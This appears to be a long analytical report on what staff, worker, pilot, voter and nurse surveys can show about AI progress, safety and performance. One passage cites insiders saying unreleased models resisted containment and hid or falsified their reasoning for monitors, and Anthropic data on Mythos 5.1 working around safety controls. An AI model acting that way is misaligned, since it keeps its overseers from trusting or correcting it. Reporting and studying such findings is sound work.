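The first term covers better algorithms, which Redwood credits with about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold speed-up gives a pace of about 1.75, just short of the threshold, while Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up gives about 1.2. The exponent is also uncertain. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with a fourfold speed-up these give paces of 1.3 and 2.1, so the higher value would put Anthropic over the threshold.

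The larger disagreement is about how much more uplift it would take to double the pace of progress. Redwood's model gives a speed-up of about 5.3 times, and Redwood believes that a model by another group, the AI Futures Project, would give about 8. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or a speed-up of about 40 times. If the staff really were four times as fast, the company was close to its threshold by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders couldn't check it. Redwood suggested that the figures could be reconciled if staff's answers mostly reflected a general impression, in which case the 4 would not measure speed, and an answer of 40 on such a survey might go with a real doubling of the pace of progress.

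There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff were too enthusiastic at first. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan a human had specified. Checking claims against a record of who did what is far more informative than asking staff for another estimate. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had concentrated on claims of success, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

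### What replaced the survey

For Mythos Preview, a judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer replaced the survey as the main evidence. This executive, who is in charge of applying the policy, had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company admitted that the basis for the judgment was hard to explain to outsiders. To illustrate it, the company described cases in which the model had fallen short.

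In one of these cases, an employee asked the model for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, even after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software interface worked, when a single test would have settled the question. In a third, it reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. These are mostly failures of reliability, because the model could often get the right answer when pressed. They still count against it as a replacement for a researcher, since nobody would be checking every paragraph. The cases don't rule out that better scaffolding could do the checking, but Anthropic doubted this because several of its staff had been working on such problems for months.

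By September, the staff survey no longer had its own section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives staff's extensive everyday use of the model as the most important reason for concluding that it could not replace the company's researchers. The other evidence included an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, internal measures of research speed, tests by METR, and a new test called CoBench.

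CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The model being tested receives the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at a past date, and has to find the underlying cause of a fault. A second language model then compares that diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower than that.

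This is clearly better than asking for opinions, because each problem has a known answer and a success rate can be calculated from the number of problems. But the 85% mark is Anthropic's own judgment, the grader can make mistakes, and diagnosing faults is only part of a researcher's job. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly worse than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might understate Mythos 5.1's ability because the model tended to carry out shorter investigations.

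Anthropic still relied on staff opinion after it dropped the survey. "We have been using it and it doesn't seem close" is a judgment by employees, and without the survey there is no count of how many agree. Anthropic keeps many of its internal measures of research speed secret, so outsiders can't use them to check this judgment. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also drew on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, as well as benchmark scores and METR's own tests.

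### Two dozen worried insiders

Journalists can also collect staff opinion without the company choosing whom to ask. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The story relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

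The number of sources is almost no evidence of how common the view was. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were this worried, that would still be 100 people, about four times the two dozen sources in the story. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A reporter could therefore find two dozen sources about as easily if 1% of staff were worried as if 60% were, and could accurately write "many employees" in either case.

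The sources' accounts are better evidence than the number of sources. They told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. These are reports of events, and they come at least partly from people whose careers and shares depend on the companies doing well. But the sources were anonymous, and the story doesn't give the number of tests or the proportion in which these things happened, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

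In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even at a cost.

Anthropic's September figures look more reassuring. Its monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and no long-term strategic deception. Both accounts can be right, because Mills's sources were describing unreleased models, and Anthropic has acknowledged having at least two that it doesn't plan to release publicly. The 0.01% also counts only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models, so the monitoring may be catching a smaller share of these cases than before.

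The employees' fear is also not evidence that the models work badly, since most of it came from how capable they had become.

### Why staff surveys are still worth having

Outsiders can test a public model, as METR did with Opus 4.6, but the developer's employees know the most about a model that isn't public. Redwood criticised the Mythos survey because it considered the information important. It described surveys of staff, managers and leaders as one of the best available ways to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research, particularly when the model is not public.

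Redwood Research and METR want somewhat different surveys. METR asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, finer answer options and a description of how long each person had used the model. Redwood cared less about an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understood exactly what they were estimating and had thought about it in detail. A broad sample is better for learning how much AI helps the whole company, while a few expert users are better for finding out what a model can do at its best.

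If one engineer has a record of the model completing a week-long research project without help, the model can do that project, even if everyone else surveyed believes it can't. Employees who have never seen the model do this provide much weaker evidence that it can't, particularly if they haven't tried. A developer that wants to rule out a capability therefore needs to know who attempted the task, with which tools and how many times, as well as what they think.

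Redwood would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys and interviews, using the same definitions at every AI company. Employees might then feel less pressure to reassure their employer, and a "fourfold" gain would mean the same thing at each company.

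## Have worker surveys predicted accidents in other industries?

Anthropic began surveying its staff about its models only in 2025, but other industries have surveyed workers about safety for decades. Researchers have compared the answers with later injuries and found that the surveys predict them, though weakly. NASA ran a more ambitious survey that asked thousands of pilots to count specific safety events. Its design was mostly sound, but weak data undermined it.

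### Safety climate and injuries

Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much priority their employer gives to safety. Researchers measure it with questions about safety policies, training and managers' behaviour, then average the answers across a team or site. Most of the answers are beliefs, but workers can base them on what they see their managers do when a safety rule would delay a job.

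In 2009, Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety. Higher ratings of safety climate went with fewer accidents and injuries, but the correlation was only −0.14 for individual workers' ratings, compared with −0.39 for group ratings. Group ratings may correlate more strongly because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Injuries are also rare, so whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck.

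These correlations don't show that the surveys predicted anything, because many of the studies measured safety climate after the injuries had happened. Workers who have just seen a colleague break an arm will probably think less of their employer's safety rules. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated the studies that measured safety climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterward.

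| What the studies compared | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Group's safety climate with later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Earlier injuries with group's safety climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| Earlier injuries with individuals' own ratings | 32 | −0.16 |

Injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few samples. Both effects probably exist. The link between climate and later injuries also varied between studies. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the setting, so in some workplaces the survey might not predict injuries at all.

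A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If climate scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, the share of workplaces with an above-average climate that went on to have below-average injuries would be:

½ + arcsin(0.24)/π = 0.58

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A below-average climate score would have a likelihood ratio of 0.58 / 0.42, or about 1.4, as evidence that a workplace will have above-average injuries. The score would help an inspector decide which of several hundred sites to visit first, but it would be weak evidence about any one site.

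Some of that predictive power may come from past injuries. A dangerous site tends to stay dangerous, so last year's injuries could both lower the climate score and predict next year's injuries. If injury rates in successive years had a correlation of 0.8, the −0.29 correlation between climate and past injuries would be enough to produce a correlation of −0.29 × 0.8, or −0.23, between climate and later injuries. The survey would then add almost no predictive power beyond that of the accident log. If the correlation between years were 0.4, past injuries would explain only about half of the correlation between climate and later injuries.

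The type of question matters too. Workers' views of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, and were the only part of safety climate that predicted injuries consistently across settings. Many questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was. Beus and colleagues think such questions don't belong in a measure of climate, because some work, such as oil drilling, is risky however well a company manages it. Including them made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger than it was.

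Climate surveys also go out of date. They predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because managers, staff and equipment had changed in the meantime.

A more recent meta-analysis, *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), looked at what creates a good safety climate. It calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", but bases this on earlier reviews, including the two above. "Robust" here means that several reviews found the link, not that the link is strong.

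### Injury records and hospitals

Injury records also contain errors. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. Workers at badly run sites may have more to fear and so report less. Those sites would then look safer in the records than they are, and the true link between climate and injuries would be stronger than the measured one.

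This problem is particularly awkward in hospitals, where staff surveys are meant to help protect patients as well as workers. Both meta-analyses include hospital staff, but they count injuries to workers, so their correlations may not hold for harm to patients. Comparing a hospital's survey with its own error reports can also mislead. Suppose staff at one hospital make 100 medication errors and report 60, while staff at another make 150 but report only 45 because they fear blame. The hospital with the better safety culture then appears to have the worse record. A fair comparison needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on staff's willingness to report it, such as a review of patients' medical records.

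### NASA asks pilots to count

A climate survey can rank workplaces but can't give a failure rate. NASA tried to estimate one from people's reports through its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The program began in 1997, after a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by a factor of five within ten years. Fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a safety measure is working, so NASA wanted to track more common events, such as bird strikes, icing and engine failures. It thought the people who saw these events every day were the best source.

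The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the project. Its report, *Aviation Safety* (2009), describes unusually careful preparation. Researchers studied how pilots organise events in memory so they could group the questions to aid recall. They also tested the survey on about 600 pilots. Telephone interviews cost $85 each, compared with $67 for postal questionnaires, but had a higher response rate (81% compared with 70%). From 2001 to 2004, interviewers completed 25,720 telephone interviews with airline pilots.

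Interviewers asked pilots for counts of specific events. For example, they asked how many times an aircraft the pilot was crewing had "a spill, fire, fumes, or aircraft damage" caused by transporting hazardous materials. If a pilot reported any, the interviewer asked how many were in the cargo compartment and how many in the passenger compartment. Pilots also reported their flight hours and flight legs (a leg is one trip from take-off to landing), which supplied the denominators for event rates.

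Choosing how far back to ask was difficult. Five pilots listed from memory all their take-offs and landings in a four-week period, then listed them again using their logbooks. Based on the results, the project's survey specialist recommended asking about only the past week. But few pilots have an engine failure in any given week, and people remember one better than a routine landing. NASA tried periods of 30, 60 and 90 days in the first year of the full survey before settling on 60.

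Even so, the survey was too small to track the rarest events. NASA wanted to detect a 20% change in a rate from one year to the next, and estimated that 8,000 interviews a year would be enough for about half of its main questions. Pilots flew roughly 100 hours in 60 days, so 8,000 interviews would cover about 800,000 hours. An event occurring once in 100,000 hours would produce about eight reports a year, and a 20% change would add or remove one or two. A statistician who had worked on the project told GAO that tracking complete engine failures would take about 40,000 pilots.

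One early result suggests that surveying pilots could detect a real change. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passenger disturbances about 800 times per 100,000 flight hours. Afterwards, the rate was about 300. Crews had an obvious reason to keep the cockpit door shut, and reports of some other events didn't fall in the same way, so pilots weren't simply reporting less of everything.

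### Who was in the sample, and what they flew

NASA drew its sample at random from a public register that pilots could opt out of. It included only pilots with certain qualifications, to avoid calling people who flew small private planes. This left about 36,000 of roughly 100,000 airline pilots. The sample contained too many captains and pilots of wide-body aircraft, the large jets that fly long routes.

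This could distort the rates even if every pilot answered perfectly. In 2002, an average leg lasted 1.5 hours in the smallest class of airliner and 4.9 hours in a wide-body. If every aircraft hit a bird once in 1,000 legs, the rate would be 67 strikes per 100,000 hours in the small aircraft and 20 in the wide-bodies. A sample with too many wide-body pilots would make bird strikes look rarer per hour than they are. Calculating the rate per leg would remove the difference in this example, but not for a hazard that depends on time in the air.

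NASA's team recommended analysing each size of aircraft separately, but this was difficult because some pilots had flown several types in the 60 days the survey covered. To protect pilots' identities, the questionnaire had no question about which aircraft an event had happened on.

Two pilots on the same flight could also report the same bird strike. This doesn't affect a rate per pilot-hour, because both pilots' hours are in the denominator. If two-pilot aircraft fly 10,000 hours and hit ten birds, the pilots have 20 strikes to report over 20,000 pilot-hours, which is still one per 1,000. But an estimate of the country's total bird strikes based on these reports would be twice the true figure.

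### The dispute over the data

The survey stopped in 2004, and NASA never fully analysed the results. According to AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009), they would probably have stayed in "benign neglect" if the Associated Press had not requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, and in October 2007 a committee of the House of Representatives held hearings on the project.

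NASA told GAO it worried that someone could identify individual pilots from the data. GAO shared the concern but pointed out that other agencies let approved researchers use very sensitive data, with heavy penalties for misuse. NASA published edited versions of the data, but removing details that might identify pilots made them less useful. For example, the public files gave only the year of each interview, so researchers could not use them to check whether pilots reported more icing in winter.

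NASA also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, for an independent assessment. The resulting report, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), recommended against using the public data to calculate rates of safety events or trends in them. Many of the answers were implausibly large, including event counts and the numbers of hours and legs flown. Pilots also often rounded their answers.

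A few wrong entries can badly distort the estimated rate of a rare event. Suppose 1,000 pilots have had 50 bird strikes between them, and an interviewer types 50 instead of 5 for one pilot. The total rises from 50 to 95. The interviewing software could have flagged unlikely numbers, but NASA had built in few such checks, partly because it didn't want to second-guess pilots. The National Research Council thought asking pilots to consult their logbooks would also have helped.

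Even trained pilots could not have answered some of the questions without an analysis of the flight afterwards. Other questions were vague or had too many parts. NASA's own team worried about a question on movements of the rudder and other controls that the crew had not commanded, because pilots might not notice them or might count the autopilot's normal adjustments.

GAO judged the project more favorably, calling it "a successful proof of concept", though it also found that the survey would need changes before anyone ran it again. The two verdicts are compatible because GAO was mainly judging whether a survey like this could work, while the National Research Council was judging whether people should rely on the numbers this one had produced. The Council agreed that surveys can provide valid rates of safety events if an agency spends enough time and money on them.

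### Why voluntary reports give no rate

Aviation already had a large collection of reports from pilots. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report dangerous situations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in return for some protection from fines and other penalties. The reports often explain how an event happened, which NASA's telephone survey rarely did.

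But as with the AI Incident Database, nobody can calculate a rate from these reports, because nobody knows what share of events people report. In 2006, pilots in Kentucky tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and had a fatal crash. Reports of aircraft using the wrong runway then rose sharply, according to GAO. Pilots may not have been making the mistake more often, since the crash gave them a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise have ignored. NASA's survey avoided this problem by choosing which pilots to ask and recording answers even from those who had seen nothing.

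Even a perfect count of such events would not be a forecast of crashes. The National Research Council warned that nobody had shown that any of the lesser events analysts track are precursors of fatal accidents. Bird strikes, for example, might double without any change in the number of deaths. Similarly, an AI assistant's small errors may become more common without any change in the number of serious ones.

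### How far the comparison with AI goes

NASA's survey had four features that most AI polls lack. Its respondents were trained to recognise most of the events, the questions defined those events, and pilots reported how much they had flown. Analysts could also have checked some of the answers against other aviation records, though NASA did little of this. Gillespie and colleagues asked about mistakes "due to AI" without defining them or specifying a time period.

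A survey that copied NASA's method would miss many AI errors because people overlook them, much as pilots might overlook an uncommanded rudder movement. A faulty AI summary may also leave no trace once someone has acted on it and deleted it. Over 60 days, an office worker may send an AI assistant hundreds of requests, few of them memorable, while a pilot has only a few dozen flights to remember.

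AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic made the three changes that harmed Claude Code within 43 days, so a question about the past 60 days could have covered all three, along with some days before the first. The reported rate could therefore be an average of several different systems. NASA spent about four years preparing its survey, and an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period.

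Safety climate surveys may transfer more easily to AI, because their questions are about the employer. Two hospitals could use the same AI model to draft patients' notes, while only one gives its doctors time to check the drafts and thanks them for reporting errors. A survey of the doctors might help predict which hospital's patients will be harmed, even though the model's failure rate is the same in both.

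## How do reports and laws use surveys about AI?

Reports and laws usually cite a survey to support one of four claims: that people want something, that they use AI, that AI has harmed them, or that AI works well or badly. A survey can be excellent evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another. Reports and laws rarely allow anyone to check the answers against records, whereas a hospital that surveys its doctors about safety can later compare their answers with patients' records.

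| Claim | What the survey needs |
|---|---|
| People want a rule or a product | A representative sample, and a neutral question describing what is actually on offer |
| People or organisations use AI | Respondents who know what is in use, a definition of AI, and a date |
| People have met harm from AI | A defined event and period, and a check on false and forgotten reports |
| AI works this well, or fails this often | Counts of failures and of uses, and a check of outputs against the truth |

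Voters know best what they want, and they don't need technical knowledge to express it. A hospital's IT department may be the best respondent for a survey about AI adoption, because nurses can use software without knowing that it contains AI. A few confirmed reports of harm can justify an investigation, even though they don't show how often a system fails.

Claims about performance need the most evidence, and opinion surveys almost never supply it. Writers still make performance claims when their evidence supports only one of the other three kinds of claim. Peter Kyle did so in favour of AI when he treated Copilot users' own estimates of time saved as proof that the tool raised productivity. The best-known example against AI is the claim that 95% of companies' AI projects fail.

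### Where the 95% came from

The claim spread through the business press in August 2025. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

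The researchers compared general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, with generative AI tools built or bought for a specific task:

| Share of organisations that had | Investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the bottom right-hand cell. It includes the 40% of organisations that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but never ran a pilot. Only 15 of the 95 points are organisations that ran a pilot and did not succeed. To find out how often pilots worked, a reader has to divide by the organisations that ran one:

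success among organisations that ran a pilot = 5% / 20% = 25%

By this measure, a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool had succeeded with it, which is still a poor result. The success rate for general-purpose chatbots, also by this measure, was 80%.

Both rates are very uncertain. Challapally and colleagues call their figures "directionally accurate" and note that the sample size varied by category. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. Even in a random sample, three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and this sample was not random because the organisations had agreed to discuss their AI projects with researchers.

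### What counted as success

Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. Beside the chart, they call a tool successful if users or executives "have remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they define success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators, and they looked for a financial return six months after the pilot. A tool that staff praise but nobody tracks would meet only the first definition, while a tool in daily use with a small, well-measured benefit could meet only the second.

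Six months may also be too short. Large companies in the study took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so a company that began a pilot in October 2024 might not have finished until after the research ended. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the success rate look too low.

The researchers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now "deployed at scale". Adding up the answers would have given a failure rate per pilot, but the researchers write that they lack precise data on the total number of initiatives, and they don't publish such a rate.

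Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate for pilots. They report that about 67% of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. At those rates, at least about 33% of all projects would have reached deployment, whatever the mix of the two. However, the table containing these figures labels them as shares of all deployments, not success rates, so it isn't clear which the researchers measured.

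A company may get a return from AI that it can't measure. A procurement executive at a drug company asked the researchers how to quantify the effect of a tool that helps a team work faster without directly raising revenue or cutting costs. A count of measurable returns doesn't distinguish such a tool from one that has no effect.

Even if the 95% figure is correct, it isn't a failure rate for AI systems, because a project can fail when the software works, for example if staff refuse to use it or the manager who wanted it leaves. Challapally and colleagues blame tools that don't remember feedback or fit into a company's routines, and don't think model quality explains most of the failures. Errors probably played some part, since respondents rated concerns about output quality as the second most frequent barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. But those ratings measure how often people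 mentioned a problem, and nobody counted the errors.

The researchers also had a stake in this diagnosis. They recommend AI agents that learn and remember, and they name NANDA's own framework among those that will help determine which vendors succeed.

### How the figure changed

The meaning of the 5% first changed in the researchers' own summary. It then changed again in a Fortune article by Estrada (2025), Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), and *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, a blog post from SAS, which sells AI software.

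| Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | 5% of organisations successfully implemented a task-specific tool |
| Challapally and colleagues, summary | 5% of "integrated AI pilots" earn millions, and 95% of organisations get "zero return" |
| Estrada | About 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration" |
| Redmond Channel Partner | 95% of businesses have seen no measurable return, or 1 in 20 investments pays off |
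| SAS | 95% of AI projects "will fail" |

Each version changes what the researchers counted, what they called success, or both. Estrada's version would exclude a tool that cut a company's costs by millions, although Challapally and colleagues found some of the largest gains in that kind of work. It also reports 150 interviews, while the researchers list 52. SAS's version presents a finding about one kind of generative AI in early 2025 as a forecast for all AI projects.

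### RAND's 80%

An older figure changed in a similar way. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a study of why AI projects fail, and mentioned that more than 80% of them do, twice the rate for other technology projects. ITPro correctly attributed the 80% to research that RAND had cited. RAND itself interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, and identified five main causes of failure from those interviews.

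Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented the 80% figure as RAND's own finding. It also changed the tense, so that over 80% of projects "will fail", and replaced the comparison with other technology projects with one to technology start-ups. Start-ups fail for many reasons unrelated to whether a particular project works, such as running out of money.

Interviews in which engineers explain what went wrong can't show how often projects fail, because the engineers will describe failures whether the rate is 8% or 80%. The interviews can still be good evidence of causes, because engineers know, for example, whether their managers changed the goal halfway through a project.

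The 80% failure figure from 2024 covers AI projects in general, while the 95% figure from 2025 covers one type of generative AI tool. They also use different definitions of failure and different denominators, so the increase doesn't show that AI projects became less successful. Counting only organisations that ran a pilot lowers the second figure to 75% and reverses the apparent trend.

Company records avoid some of these problems. Chen and Stratton's data from 718 firms show that AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. The result doesn't depend on executives judging whether a project "failed", and it allows for partial success, which a count of failures doesn't. But the data cover only software, so they can't replace the 95% with a better figure for AI projects as a whole.

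### Voters and driverless trucks

Lawmakers in California have debated driverless trucks and AI in hospitals for several years, and campaigners cited surveys in both debates. In 2023 the legislature considered Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which would have required a trained human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The memo *California Voter Attitudes Toward AB 316* (Metz and Del Puppo, 2023) reported a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the polling company FM3 Research. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, published the memo.

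The interviewers described the requirement in one sentence and asked, "Would you support or oppose this bill?" Seventy-three percent of voters supported it and about one in five opposed it. Support was 74% after voters heard arguments for the bill and 69% after they heard criticism. This is good evidence of what voters wanted, because the question described the actual proposal and offered both answers. The question didn't mention what safety operators would cost, so the answers can't show how much voters would have paid for them.

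The poll also shows why voters' opinions are weak evidence about the trucks themselves. California did not allow companies to test driverless vehicles of this weight on public roads, so few respondents could have encountered one there. Most respondents (88%) had recently heard news about self-driving cars, and 57% of those said it had made them more negative. Opinions also varied with the name, as 62% viewed "self-driving trucks" unfavourably but only 42% viewed "autonomous trucks" that way. Favourable opinions hardly differed, at 20% and 17%, so most of the gap came from more people giving no opinion on the less familiar term.

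When the bill passed the state Senate, StateScoop's *California lawmakers pass bill to limit autonomous trucks* described its proponents as "nearly three-fourths of Californians according to a recent poll" and reported that they "have argued" that it offers safety protections. The poll's respondents had only chosen "support" in an interview, but a reader could easily take the article to mean that three-quarters of the state had concluded the trucks were unsafe.

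The meaning of survey evidence changed more in the case of a later bill, AB 33, which the legislature considered in 2025. It would have required a human operator in self-driving vehicles that deliver goods directly to homes, or to businesses for their own use or retail sale. In a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025), the bill's author said that nearly 80% of California voters supported the bill "because it prioritizes public safety and accountability".

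The figure probably comes from a poll by Tulchin Research. According to Air Freight News, 79% of voters in that poll supported requiring a trained operator in "any self-driving truck or delivery vehicle" on public roads. That rule is broader than AB 33, which would not have covered a driverless lorry carrying goods between warehouses. Someone who worried only about heavy lorries on motorways could have supported the rule in the poll without caring about the bill.

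The reported result doesn't support the word "because". A voter might support a human operator to protect drivers' jobs, one of the reasons the bill's supporters gave. To learn voters' reasons, a pollster has to ask for them, or describe the bill as a safety measure to some people and a jobs measure to others, then compare support.

### What the legislature's analysts used

The legislative staff who analysed these bills did not rely on polls to judge how safe the vehicles were. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), an analysis of a successor to AB 316, uses recorded incidents and estimates of how many miles a safety comparison would need. It also quotes a letter from San Francisco about emergency calls reporting driverless cars that had stopped in traffic. The city warned that these reports were "likely a fraction of the total unplanned stops", because most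 came late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call an emergency number.

San Francisco's argument about the detection rate was sound. The calls gave a minimum number of blocked streets, and the city did not present them as a rate per trip.

The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 2286* (2024) is less careful about public opinion. It refers to "notable public concern about the safety, effectiveness, jobs impact" of driverless vehicles without citing a survey. FM3's poll from the previous year would have supported at least the part about safety. This omission is the opposite of the campaigners' problem, since a poll could establish that the public is concerned.

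Records can also mislead if they lack a denominator, such as miles driven. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 33* (2025), companies had submitted 824 collision reports "for 2025" by the beginning of June, with no deaths. The analysis gives no mileage and warns that the state doesn't classify the collisions by severity. The 824 may also be a running total that includes earlier years, because it would otherwise mean about 165 collisions a month, and Abraham and colleagues found no month with more than 22 between January 2019 and February 2025.

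In the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), industry groups opposing the bill cite more than 70 million miles of autonomous driving as a "significant safety record". The passage doesn't include the number of crashes, and 70 million miles are too few to compare death rates with those of human drivers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both AB 316 and AB 2286 despite strong support in the polls. In his first veto message, he argued that the state's vehicle regulator already had the authority to make rules for heavy vehicles. Neither the polls nor the crash records could have settled that disagreement about who should decide.

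### Nurses and hospital software

In 2026 the California legislature considered AB 2575, which would require hospitals to give staff information about software that informs clinical decisions, and would protect staff who override the software. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill. Its national union, National Nurses United, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024 and cites the survey in its fact sheet for the bill.

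The union announced that the survey "finds A.I. technology degrades and undermines patient safety". The published results don't include any measure of harm to patients. They mix several kinds of answer, and some are much better evidence than others:

| What nurses reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | All respondents | 60% |
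| Their assessment doesn't match the computer's score for how ill a patient is | Those whose employer uses such scores | 69% |
| Automated handover notes don't match their assessment | Those whose employer uses such notes | 48% |
| They can't change a score that predicts a patient's outcome or risks | Those in facilities that use such scores | 40% |

The mismatch percentages apply only to some of the nurses. About half of all respondents worked with computer-generated scores of how ill patients were, so those who reported a mismatch made up about a third of the sample. Only about 12% had automated handover notes, which nurses use when passing a patient's care to another nurse, so the 48% is about 130 people, or 6% of the sample.

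A mismatch shows that the nurse or the computer was wrong, or that they were judging different things. The union itself points out that the scores leave out many of the patient's emotional and social needs. Suppose that a nurse and a computer each classify 90% of patients correctly as high or low risk, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of patients

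A nurse who sees 20 patients then has a 98% chance of disagreeing with the computer at least once, even though the two are equally accurate. To find out which is right more often, a hospital could have a third clinician assess the same patients without seeing either judgment, or compare both judgments with what happened to the patients.

Some individual accounts are more informative than the percentages. Jeff Breslin, a nurse and union official in Michigan, said he had seen handover notes that left out a patient's COVID-19 infection or extremely weakened immune system. A hospital can check a report like that against the patient's record. If the note did omit the infection, the system failed, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

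The answers about overriding scores are also good evidence, because a nurse who has tried to change a score knows whether the software allowed it and doesn't have to judge whether the score was right. These answers support the part of AB 2575 that protects a nurse's freedom to override the software. That would be true even if the software were usually correct, because a hospital would still need a way to deal with its errors.

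The question about trust seems the least technical of the four, but it may have some predictive value. It resembles questions about managers' commitment to safety, which Beus and colleagues found predicted injuries to workers most consistently. Using the trust question to predict harm would require results for each hospital and later records of harm, but the union published only a single national figure. Its members also chose whether to respond, and nurses unhappy with AI may have been more likely to respond.

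The legislature's staff again drew on sources other than surveys for evidence about performance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes studies that compared the outputs of medical software with patients' needs or outcomes. One found that a widely used tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because the developer had trained it to predict the cost of care, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. A survey of nurses could not easily have found this error, because a nurse sees one patient's score at a time and it appears only when someone compares thousands of scores.

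### Hospital adoption, and a claim in AI's favour

The debate over AB 2575 also includes a sound use of a survey. Another analysis by the California Legislature cites a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 79%, or about half of all hospitals, used models from the company that supplied their electronic records system. The survey is used here as evidence of adoption, and hospitals are well placed to report what software they use.

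The California Labor Federation, the bill's other co-sponsor, cites the same figure less precisely in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The Federation writes that an estimated 65% of hospitals are "already using AI tools", which broadens "predictive models" to "AI tools" and uses a 2023 figure to describe 2026. This probably makes AI look less common than it is, since hospitals have adopted many generative tools since then. The share doesn't measure whether any of the tools work.

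The California Legislature analysis also cites physicians' preferences as evidence of what AI can do. It reports that physicians preferred answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, to other physicians' answers on eight of nine clinical criteria. This is stronger evidence than a poll about AI in general, because the physicians were judging particular answers in their own field. But they were comparing written answers, and a doctor's work also includes examining the patient and deciding what to ask. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could replace a doctor, just as nurses' distrust of a model doesn't show that it is inaccurate.

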